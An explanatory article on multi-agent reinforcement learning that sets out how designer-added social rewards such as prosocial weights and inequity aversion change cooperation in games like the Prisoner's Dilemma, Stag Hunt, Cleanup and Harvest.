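# Engineered social rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

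## Social dilemmas and rewards that the designer adds

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. In many environments, agents that pursue only their own rewards end up with less than they could have earned together. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to fix this by adding social terms to the rewards, such as a penalty for earning more than the others or a bonus when the others do well. Humans evolved such concerns, but an artificial agent has them only if a designer, or a search that the designer sets up, puts them into its reward.

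### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step an agent receives an observation, such as the coloured squares around it on a map, and picks an action. The world then changes and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy is the rule that links observations to actions, and it is usually held in a neural network. Learning adjusts the network so that the policy earns a higher expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

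The simplest way to train a group is to use independent learners. Each agent has its own network and its own reward, and it treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how the others learn. Each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so a policy that earned high rewards early in training may stop doing so later.

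### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. The smallest examples have two players who choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. The tables below use the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

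| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does (4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Two self-interested players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too, and defecting is attractive only because the other player might defect.

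Game theorists call the two motives for defecting greed and fear. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator gets. Greed means T > R, and fear means P > S. A game is a social dilemma if at least one of these holds and also R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

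### Dilemmas played out over time

These tables treat cooperation as a single choice between two actions. But people who share a fishery or maintain an irrigation canal cooperate through many small actions and to varying degrees, and each party sees only part of what the others are doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies instead of single actions. They defined a game played over many steps as a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run returns against each other satisfy the inequalities above. To check a game, they trained agents under conditions that encouraged peaceful or aggressive play, paired the resulting policies, and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table.

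"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" compares two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while after two hits. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemma payoff tables under some settings, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This is probably because the harder skill to learn is aiming at a rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack. Payoff tables don't show how hard a policy is to learn, which can determine whether agents trained from scratch ever cooperate.

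### Cleanup and Harvest

Two later games became the usual test beds for social rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives their standard rules. In both games, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares and earns one point for each apple it eats. Agents can also fire a fining beam. If the beam hits another agent, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but there is no penalty for a miss.

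In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. On each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with probability one half, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing at 40%. Each episode starts just above that level, so agents have no apples to eat until one of them cleans the river. An agent gets no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while at the river.

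In Harvest, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the episode. Harvest is therefore a commons problem, in which everyone must limit how much they take, whereas Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone must give up reward to provide what benefits everyone.

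Researchers vary these rules, so raw scores from different papers can't be compared directly. Harvest began as a twelve-player game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Its beam took the target out of play for 25 steps but didn't fine anyone. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of such games, uses seven agents in both games.

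### Testing for a dilemma with a Schelling diagram

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers instead draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many other players cooperate. One line shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what that player earns by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the defection line runs from 1 to 4 and the cooperation line from 0 to 3, so defecting earns more at both ends. In the Stag Hunt, the lines cross because defecting earns more if the other player defects (1 against 0), but cooperating earns more if the other player cooperates (4 against 3).

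A game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. First, a player gets more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Second, a player gets more reward when everyone cooperates than when they are the only cooperator among defectors. Third, a player gets more reward by defecting than by cooperating when all the others defect (fear), when all the others cooperate (greed), or in both cases.

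Nobody can derive the Schelling diagram's payoff lines for cooperators and defectors on paper for Cleanup or Harvest, so Hughes and colleagues made some agents cooperate and others defect. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced those agents to cooperate. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

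Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In their version of Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed. Apples needed at least three cleaners, and once enough agents cleaned, a free-rider earned more than a cleaner. In their open-field Harvest, the motive was fear. One defector was enough to ruin the patches for everyone, but when the others cooperated, an agent did better by cooperating too. These results suggest that restraint in Harvest could sustain itself once all seven agents had learned it, while agents in Cleanup would always be tempted to stop cleaning.

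Such a diagram compares only the policies the researchers chose. Leibo and colleagues note that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree and that a cut-off has to separate the cooperative policies from the defecting ones. Different sets of policies might give different lines.

### Measuring how a group does

One agent's score can rise while the group's score falls, so Perolat and colleagues introduced measures for the group as a whole. Most later work uses some of them.

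- Collective return is the total reward that the environment pays the group in an episode, whoever receives it. Some papers divide it by the number of steps.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With N agents and returns R₁ to R_N, it is 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady eating over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a group that strips the orchard early scores far lower.

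Equality is 1 when all agents have the same return and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. Five agents with one apple each also score 1, so equality means little without the collective return. Fines affect both measures. One hit with the beam removes 51 points from the collective return without changing the number of apples collected, and if fines push some returns below zero, equality can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

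Collective return alone can mislead because it can hide inequality between agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five Cleanup agents whose reward rose with the others' average outcome. The group produced 1,530 apples, the most of any learner compared, but its poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

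### What self-interested learners do

Independent learners without a social term do badly in both games. The baseline agents of Hughes and colleagues found no socially good outcome in either. In the seven-agent Cleanup of Guo and colleagues, agents rewarded only for their own apples finished with a return of 0, while agents that also received half the reward for others' apples reached 1,780. In open-field Harvest, the selfish agents got 67, while agents that each received the group's total reward got 420. In the newest runs, Mohamed and colleagues also found that plain learners rarely clean. Adding one social term doubled their collective return in Harvest and made agents eat apples four times later on average. Language models that play without further training also do badly. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in variants of the two games and found that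 cleaning mostly fell to fewer and fewer agents and that every team exhausted its orchard.

The original twelve-player Harvest shows most clearly how the failure unfolds. For about 900 episodes, the agents trained by Perolat and colleagues were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting, and the orchard began to collapse partway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game with a beam, which left fewer of them to pick apples. They had not learned restraint. Without the beam, agents frequently used up the apples before the episode ended, so a good sustainability score does not prove that a policy is cooperative.

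Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. One is the problem of collective action. An agent that tries cleaning gets no reward for it, loses time it could have spent in the orchard, and may not make any apples grow by itself. If apples do appear, the agents already in the orchard eat them first. Every agent therefore learns by trial and error to stay away from the river.

The other reason is delay. In Harvest, an agent gets one point as soon as it eats an apple, but the harm comes later as slower regrowth. A spot with one neighbouring apple takes 200 steps on average to regrow, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a point 200 steps away is worth about 0.13 now. With three neighbours, the average wait is 20 steps and the point is worth about 0.82. To learn restraint, an agent has to connect eating an apple now with a shortage that builds up over hundreds of steps, while four other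 agents are also eating.

Delay alone does not seem to prevent agents from learning to harvest sustainably. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, a single agent learning alone on a small map came close to the best sustainable way of harvesting. That agent suffered all the harm from its own overharvesting, whereas in a group most of the harm falls on others, as does most of the benefit of restraint. The single-agent and group maps differed in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

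### Why not pay everyone the group total?

If private rewards create a conflict of interest, the designer can remove it by giving every agent the sum of all rewards, so that all agents have the same goal. A learning problem remains, and *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of it.

An agent that learns from a shared team reward faces the credit assignment problem: it is rewarded for things its teammates did out of its sight, and it cannot tell these from the results of its own actions. The larger the group, the less of the agent's reward depends on its own behaviour. A second form of the problem is the lazy agent. Suppose two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one is already the better shot. Whenever the weaker player shoots, the team does worse than if the stronger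 one had, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. In the long run this lowers its own reward as much as its teammate's, but it stays idle because practising lowers the team's reward in the short run.

The results of Guo and colleagues in *SocialJax* support this in one game but not the other. In Cleanup, the shared total gave a return of 970, well short of the 1,780 that agents reached when another agent's apple counted half as much as their own. In open-field Harvest, the shared total gave the best return of any arrangement they tried, 420 against 283 for the half-weight version. The shared total is therefore a strong baseline that any social reward should be tested against. Hughes and colleagues left it out of their 2018 comparison, partly because a group's total may be private information in realistic settings, and partly because they wanted to study how concern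 for others can arise in individual agents, and a shared reward assumes that concern from the start.

### Adding a term to the reward

The alternative is to leave each agent its own reward and add something to it. The reward that the environment pays, such as the point for an apple, is the extrinsic reward. In reinforcement learning an intrinsic reward, or intrinsic motivation, is "any interpretable term added to a reward function", in the words of Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Agent i then learns from

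uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ,

where rᵢ is the extrinsic reward and Fᵢ the designer's term. The term is social if it depends on the other agents, for instance on what they earn or how much they clean. Mathematically this is the same as reward shaping, the old practice of adding hints to a reward to speed up learning. The difference lies in the interpretation, since researchers read the term as a mechanism inside the agent and not as a feature of the world.

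The names of these terms can be misleading. In inequity aversion, a model of fairness from economics, researchers call the penalty for earning less than others "envy" and the penalty for earning more "guilt". Other agents have a "reputation" term, which compares their visible contributions with those of the group. These names all refer to quantities in a formula. The program subtracts a number from a "guilty" agent's reward when it is ahead, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether the agent feels anything.

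Agents learn from uᵢ, but a fair comparison uses only the group's extrinsic reward, because otherwise a designer could make any group look successful by adding large bonuses. Most of the added terms that researchers have tried are computed from the other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues object that these rewards are available in simulation but rarely outside it, since cars from rival manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

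## What the mathematics says about changing an agent's payoffs

When a designer adds a term F to an agent's reward, the agent learns to play a different game from the one defined by the environment's rewards. If the game is small enough to write as a table, one can find the difference by adding F to every entry and working out what self-interested players would do with the new payoffs. An action is dominant if it gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone, so independent learners can converge to it.

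### A share in the other player's reward

The simplest social term gives an agent a share in its partner's reward. With a prosocial weight p, agent i learns from

uᵢ = (1 − p)rᵢ + p rⱼ.

An agent with p = 0 is selfish, one with p = 0.5 weights both players' rewards equally, and one with p = 1 ignores its own reward. In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

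If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, so u = 5p, while defecting gives both 1, so u = 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when p ≥ 0.2. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives u = 3 and defecting gives u = 5(1 − p), so cooperating is at least as good when p ≥ 0.4. Cooperation therefore dominates when p ≥ 0.4, with a tie at exactly 0.4 if the partner cooperates. Each threshold is one of the two motives for defecting, divided by the 5-point gap between the exploiter's and victim's payoffs. Fear gives (1 − 0)/5 = 0.2, and greed gives (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

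With a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. If both agents have such a weight and make fixed choices, the two stable outcomes are those in which one cooperates and the other exploits it. A modest share in each other's reward can thus produce lasting inequality instead of mutual cooperation.

Above 0.4, the agent cooperates even with a partner that gives no weight to its payoff. A selfish partner defects every time and gets 5, while the prosocial agent gets 0. The pair's total is 5 instead of the 2 that two defectors would get, but the prosocial agent gets less than the 1 it would receive if both defected.

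In larger groups, the required weight can be much higher. In a public goods game, each of n players can keep a dollar or contribute it, and every contributed dollar pays an amount a to each player. If an agent puts weight 1 − p on its own payoff and divides p equally among the others, it gives up 1 − p by contributing and gains a, so it contributes when p > 1 − a. If the group doubles each dollar and splits it equally, a is 2/n, so p must be above 0.5 with four players and above 0.9 with twenty.

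In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep in a general social dilemma while cooperation remains dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that share is 0.6. Whether it shrinks as the group grows depends on which agents affect one another and whether agents can direct transfers to particular partners. In some games, larger groups need no more sharing if the transfers are well arranged, while in others agents must give away almost all their reward.

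### An aversion to unequal outcomes

The formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people act selfishly in some economic experiments and fairly in others. If player i receives xᵢ in a game with N players, its utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

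where the sums run over the other players. The α term is the penalty for being behind and the β term the penalty for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the poorer player. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind would pay a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from the player in front.

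The table gives one player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma under four different rewards.

| Outcome for the player | Points only | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Defects, other cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inequity-averse player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 − 5β. Once β reaches 0.4, this is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any α and β, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects falls from 1 to −5α.

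Both motives have a threshold of 0.4 because, for two players, they are the same whenever the agent is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula then simplifies to (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ, which is the prosocial reward with p = β and puts a positive weight on the partner's reward. When the agent is behind, the formula becomes (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ. The weight on the partner's reward is then negative, so the agent benefits from reducing it.

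This difference affects learning. Suppose two agents have learned to defect and one of them tries cooperating. With p = 0.4, its reward rises from 1 to 2, so it has a reason to continue. With inequity aversion, its reward drops to zero or below, and it goes back to defecting. A large enough prosocial weight removes the equilibrium in which both agents defect, whereas inequity aversion leaves it in place and adds a cooperative one that the agents still have to find. This gets harder as α increases. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, a player needs to be at least 67% sure that its partner will cooperate before cooperating gives it the higher expected reward. With α = 1, it needs to be 92% sure.

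However, a selfish partner cannot exploit an inequity-averse agent in the same way. If the players move one after the other, a case Fehr and Schmidt discuss, a second mover with β above 0.4 copies the first mover's choice, so even a selfish first mover does better to cooperate (3 points against 1). If the second mover instead has p above 0.4, it cooperates whatever the first mover does, so a selfish first mover defects and gets 5.

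With more players, a few selfish ones can stop everyone from cooperating. Suppose that in a five-player public goods game, each dollar contributed pays 0.75 to every player, and one player never contributes. If one of the four contributors holds back a dollar, it saves 0.25. It also narrows its gap with the free-rider, which adds α/4 to its utility, but it moves ahead of the other three contributors, which subtracts 3β/4. With α = β = 0.6, the gain is 0.40 and the loss is 0.45, so cooperation holds. If α is 1.5, the gain rises to 0.625 and the contributor does better by holding back. With two free-riders, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, however strongly the other three dislike being ahead.

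Punishment reverses the role of α, because a player who hates being behind will pay to reduce a free-rider's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a single such player can sustain full contributions if a + β is at least 1 and if removing one dollar from another player costs less than α/((N − 1)(1 + α)). For five players and α = 1, the limit is 12.5 cents. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest is well below this limit, costing the equivalent of 2 cents per dollar removed. But the theorem assumes separate stages for contributing and punishing, and it is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to avoid that equilibrium because full contribution is the obvious solution that treats everyone alike, but agents that start from random behaviour have no such reason to choose full contribution.

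### Starting beliefs in the Stag Hunt

When β is above 0.4, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, which has a good and a bad equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, ask which of the two a pair of learners will reach. In their model, each player starts with a belief q, the probability that its partner will hunt. The player makes the choice with the highest expected payoff given this belief, then adjusts q toward what its partner did. If both players start out confident enough to hunt, each sees the other hunt and grows more confident, but if both start below that threshold, they forage and grow more pessimistic. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

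Suppose each player receives 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging whatever the partner does, and −2 for hunting alone, and let q be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish player expects 2q − 2(1 − q) from hunting, which matches or exceeds the 1 from foraging only if q is at least 0.75. A player that weighs both players' rewards equally expects 2q − 0.5(1 − q) from hunting and −0.5q + (1 − q) from foraging, because when either player hunts alone, their rewards of −2 and 1 average to −0.5. The two expected rewards are equal at q = 0.375, half the selfish player's threshold.

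Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for every two-player game in which the payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g. Here h is the payoff for joint hunting, c for foraging while the other hunts, m for joint foraging, and g for hunting alone. The belief needed to hunt is

q* = ((m − g) − p(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c),

which falls as p rises. Raising either player's prosocial weight therefore enlarges the basin of joint hunting. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish players both start above the threshold in about 6% of cases and both below it in 56%. When one of them has p = 0.5, the figures are 16% and 28%, and when both do, 39% and 14%. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how quickly each player changes its mind.

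A designer who controls only one agent can thus have a selfish reason to make it prosocial, because the pair will more often end up with 2 points each instead of 1. This holds only if the partner learns. If the partner always forages, an agent that keeps hunting gets −2 per round instead of the 1 it would get by foraging.

By the theorem, a high enough weight makes hunting the best choice whatever the partner does, but that weight may have to be extreme. In the example it is 1, so the agent ignores its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn against weights near 1 in games with more options, because such an agent may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair. An agent with p = 0.9 would give up 5 points to give its partner 1, since −0.5 + 0.9 is positive. With p at or below 0.5, an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than it gives up.

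The result also depends on the game being a Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium and neither gains by deserting a joint hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, making one agent prosocial may only expose it to exploitation. Designers of a large simulated world often do not know in advance which kind of game it contains.

### Making cooperation pay in the short term

All these calculations assume that an agent's reward immediately reflects the full result of its choice, which isn't true in Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps because its penalties arrive immediately. They model a short stretch of play in which a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, regardless of how many others cooperate. If a fraction x of a large group cooperates, the average reward is d − (d − c)x.

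An agent with an aversion to being ahead receives less for defecting, namely

d − β(d − c)x.

A cooperator is never ahead, so it still receives c. The more agents cooperate, the less a defector's lead is worth, and if the value of that lead falls below c, cooperation can sustain itself even if no agent plans far into the future. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this aversion to being ahead helps when early learning happens to produce several cooperators. They use this to explain why it worked well in Cleanup but helped only slightly in Harvest.

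Defecting becomes worse than cooperating only if βx is greater than 1, which is a stricter condition than they mention. It requires β to be greater than 1, outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt allow, because cooperation in this short-term model doesn't yet benefit anyone else. An agent can reduce its lead only by giving up reward, which is the behaviour that Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with β = 0.05. Their agents are penalised at every step on a fading sum of recent rewards, so the same apple is penalised many times. If the sum fades by less than 5% per step, the penalties for one apple add up to more than one point.

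The argument for aversion to being behind relies on punishment. On its own, the aversion makes cooperation less attractive, because cooperators are the ones who fall behind. But it also gives them a motive to fine those ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues represent both effects as losses proportional to the gap between cooperators and the average, (d − c)(1 − x), with cooperators losing k_C times this gap and defectors k_D times. Cooperators then do better than defectors when (k_D − k_C)(1 − x) is greater than 1. If k_D exceeds k_C by 2, for example, cooperators do better until half the group cooperates, and beyond that the gap is too small to deter defectors.

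This conclusion depends on the assumption that punishment falls mainly on defectors, so that k_D is larger than k_C. Hughes and colleagues suggest that cooperating may be the easiest way to avoid a punishing agent, as when an agent in Harvest stays away from a guarded patch, and that punishers may avoid hitting one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but neither follows from the reward formula, which penalises an agent for being behind whether the others got ahead through greed or luck. The agents must also learn to punish. Hughes and colleagues expect this where agents learn to defect first, as in Harvest, and they use it to explain why the penalty helped there and not in Cleanup. They built the argument to explain results they already had, so those results do not test it independently.

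### How social rewards differ from potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is supposed to speed up learning without changing the task, but badly chosen hints can change it by accident. If an agent gets a bonus for every step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a hint must have to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives the extra reward

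F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, these extra rewards cancel. The potential an agent gains by entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, and if the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term will change the best policy in some environment.

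*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended both results to games with many players and many states. If each agent receives its own potential-based term, the Nash equilibria stay the same. Any other term changes them in at least some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, each round has only a start and an end, so a potential-based term adds the same constant to all four of a player's payoffs, and defection still dominates. The prosocial term instead adds 5p to the payoff for cooperating with a defector and subtracts 5p from the payoff for exploiting a cooperator.

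A social reward is useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it changes the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, accepts that this may be good engineering but argues that researchers must report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes two ways to add complicated intrinsic rewards without changing the best policy: converting them to potential-based form or shrinking them to zero during training. Either method would defeat the purpose of a social reward in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agents would end up in the original game, where each does better by defecting.

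In a Stag Hunt, the choice between shaping and changing the agents' goals is less clear, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on certain learners as giving them different initial estimates of their actions' values. These estimates can determine which equilibrium the learners reach, as starting beliefs do in Peysakhovich and Lerer's model. Garrido-Merchán likewise notes that shaping in general preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one is reached. A designer who knows that agents avoid the stag only because they fear the others won't hunt it could therefore try shaping first, which leaves the agents' goals unchanged.

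### Deep learners in large games

Proofs about equilibria show where learning could stop, but not whether a neural network will get there. The agents in Peysakhovich and Lerer's model always choose the best response to an explicit belief. A deep learner changes its policy gradually, while its partners are changing too. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the network's design can influence which equilibrium it reaches, and that their theorem does not account for this. They add that sharing rewards makes each agent's reward noisier when its actions have little effect on the others, so learning may slow down even though the incentives have improved.

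Guarantees for independent deep learners are rare. One of the widest classes of games for which Garrido-Merchán reports a proof that independent learners converge is the Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks how each agent's return changes when only that agent changes its policy. Games in which all agents receive the same reward belong to this class, but games in which agents keep part of their own reward generally have no such guarantee. Even where the proof applies, it shows only that the learners reach some equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Full sharing puts Cleanup in this class, but it did worse than half-weight sharing in the runs of Guo and colleagues.

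No one can calculate the required prosocial weight for such games on paper either. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training. They first trained seven agents on their own rewards, and in Harvest the agents exhausted the apples. They then lowered the share of reward that each agent kept in steps, with 9,000 training episodes per step and five separate runs. The highest share that still gave a collective return statistically as good as the best was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. These shares correspond to prosocial weights of about 0.7, well above the 0.4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Harvest, the average collective return rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their reward to 540 when they kept 0.29.

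These figures depend on the learners as well as the games. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had trained alone and had never learned to overharvest in a group, cooperation emerged even when the agents kept slightly more of their own reward. Aligned incentives did not guarantee a good result. Seven Harvest agents that weighed everyone's reward equally collected less in total than one trained agent could collect alone, so all seven would have been better off if six had done nothing.

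## Experiments with rewards for fairness

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares players' payoffs at the end of a game. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest collect apples one at a time over 1,000 steps, so they need to know who is ahead during the episode to learn from inequality. Hughes and colleagues found a way to track this as the game goes on, and researchers still use their inequity-averse agent as a baseline for new fairness rewards.

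### Reward traces

Comparing rewards one step at a time would mislead the agents. If one eats an apple now and another eats one four steps later, each looks richer than the other for a single step, although they have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a reward trace, a running sum of its rewards in which older ones count for less. The trace of agent j at step t is

eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

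where rⱼ(t) is the extrinsic reward at that step, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how fast the trace fades. At each step, the program shrinks all the old traces by the factor γλ and adds what each agent has just earned. It then compares agent i's trace with everyone else's and subtracts two penalties from the reward that agent i learns from:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (αᵢ/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (βᵢ/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

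Each agent also observes everybody's trace, so its policy can respond to who is ahead. (In the 2018 paper, a misprint in the last term of the formula subtracts agent j's trace from itself.)

If γλ is 0.9, an agent that eats one apple every ten steps has a trace that averages 1, while an agent that has spent the last 50 steps cleaning has a trace close to zero. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With β = 0.05, an agent that eats at this rate and leads the other four agents' traces by 1 loses 0.05 points per step, or half of the 1 point it earns per apple. With α = 5, an agent that trails the other four by 1 loses 5 points per step, which is fifty times what it would earn by eating an apple every ten steps.

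### Cleanup and Harvest respond to different penalties

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five independent learners with an actor-critic method. In each agent's network, one output (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the return. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. Each agent gathered experience through 24 copies playing separate runs of the game in parallel. The baseline agents learned the same way but without penalties.

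In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large collective return that the baseline agents never achieved. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because this makes apples grow for the others to eat. The agents discover this quickly by trial and error. But the method works only if a large share of the group has the penalty.

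The penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation in Cleanup. It leads agents to fine others, which may push those others to try something new, but the fines don't make cleaning more attractive than other ways of avoiding the beam.

In Harvest, the results were reversed. The penalty for being ahead gave only a small improvement over the baseline, while the penalty for being behind gave a much larger one in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. A single agent with this penalty was enough to make the group of five harvest sustainably, by fining the agents that ate too much.

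The reward trace helps explain why the agent punishes. A fine lowers the target's trace by 50. If γλ is 0.9 and the target normally eats an apple every ten steps, its trace takes about 37 steps to climb back above zero. During that time, a shooter whose own trace is near zero receives no penalty for trailing that agent. An agent averse to being ahead has the opposite incentive, because hitting someone puts it far ahead of them. With five agents and β = 0.05, a 50-point lead over one of them reduces the agent's reward by 0.625 points at once and by about 6 points in total as the fine fades from the trace. Such agents solved Cleanup without losing reward to fines on the scale seen in Harvest.

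Hughes and colleagues call the Harvest solution grossly inefficient because the group loses so much reward to fines. They compare it to laboratory games in which people pay to punish free-riders. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, so policing improves the collective return only if the apples it saves are worth more than the fines.

They argue that the penalty for being ahead has so little effect in Harvest because it is a noisy signal. An agent may pull ahead because it is stripping a patch bare, or because it happens to stand in a dense patch that regrows quickly. The arrangement of apples changes constantly, so the penalty is only loosely related to overharvesting. Restraint is also harder to discover than cleaning, because the agent has to learn not to do something.

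### Delivering the penalty late

Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequity to test whether they help because they arrive immediately or only because they make defecting less rewarding. In Cleanup, the delayed penalty for being ahead no longer increased the collective return. In Harvest, the delayed penalty for being behind no longer led to effective policing, so the gain in apples eaten disappeared.

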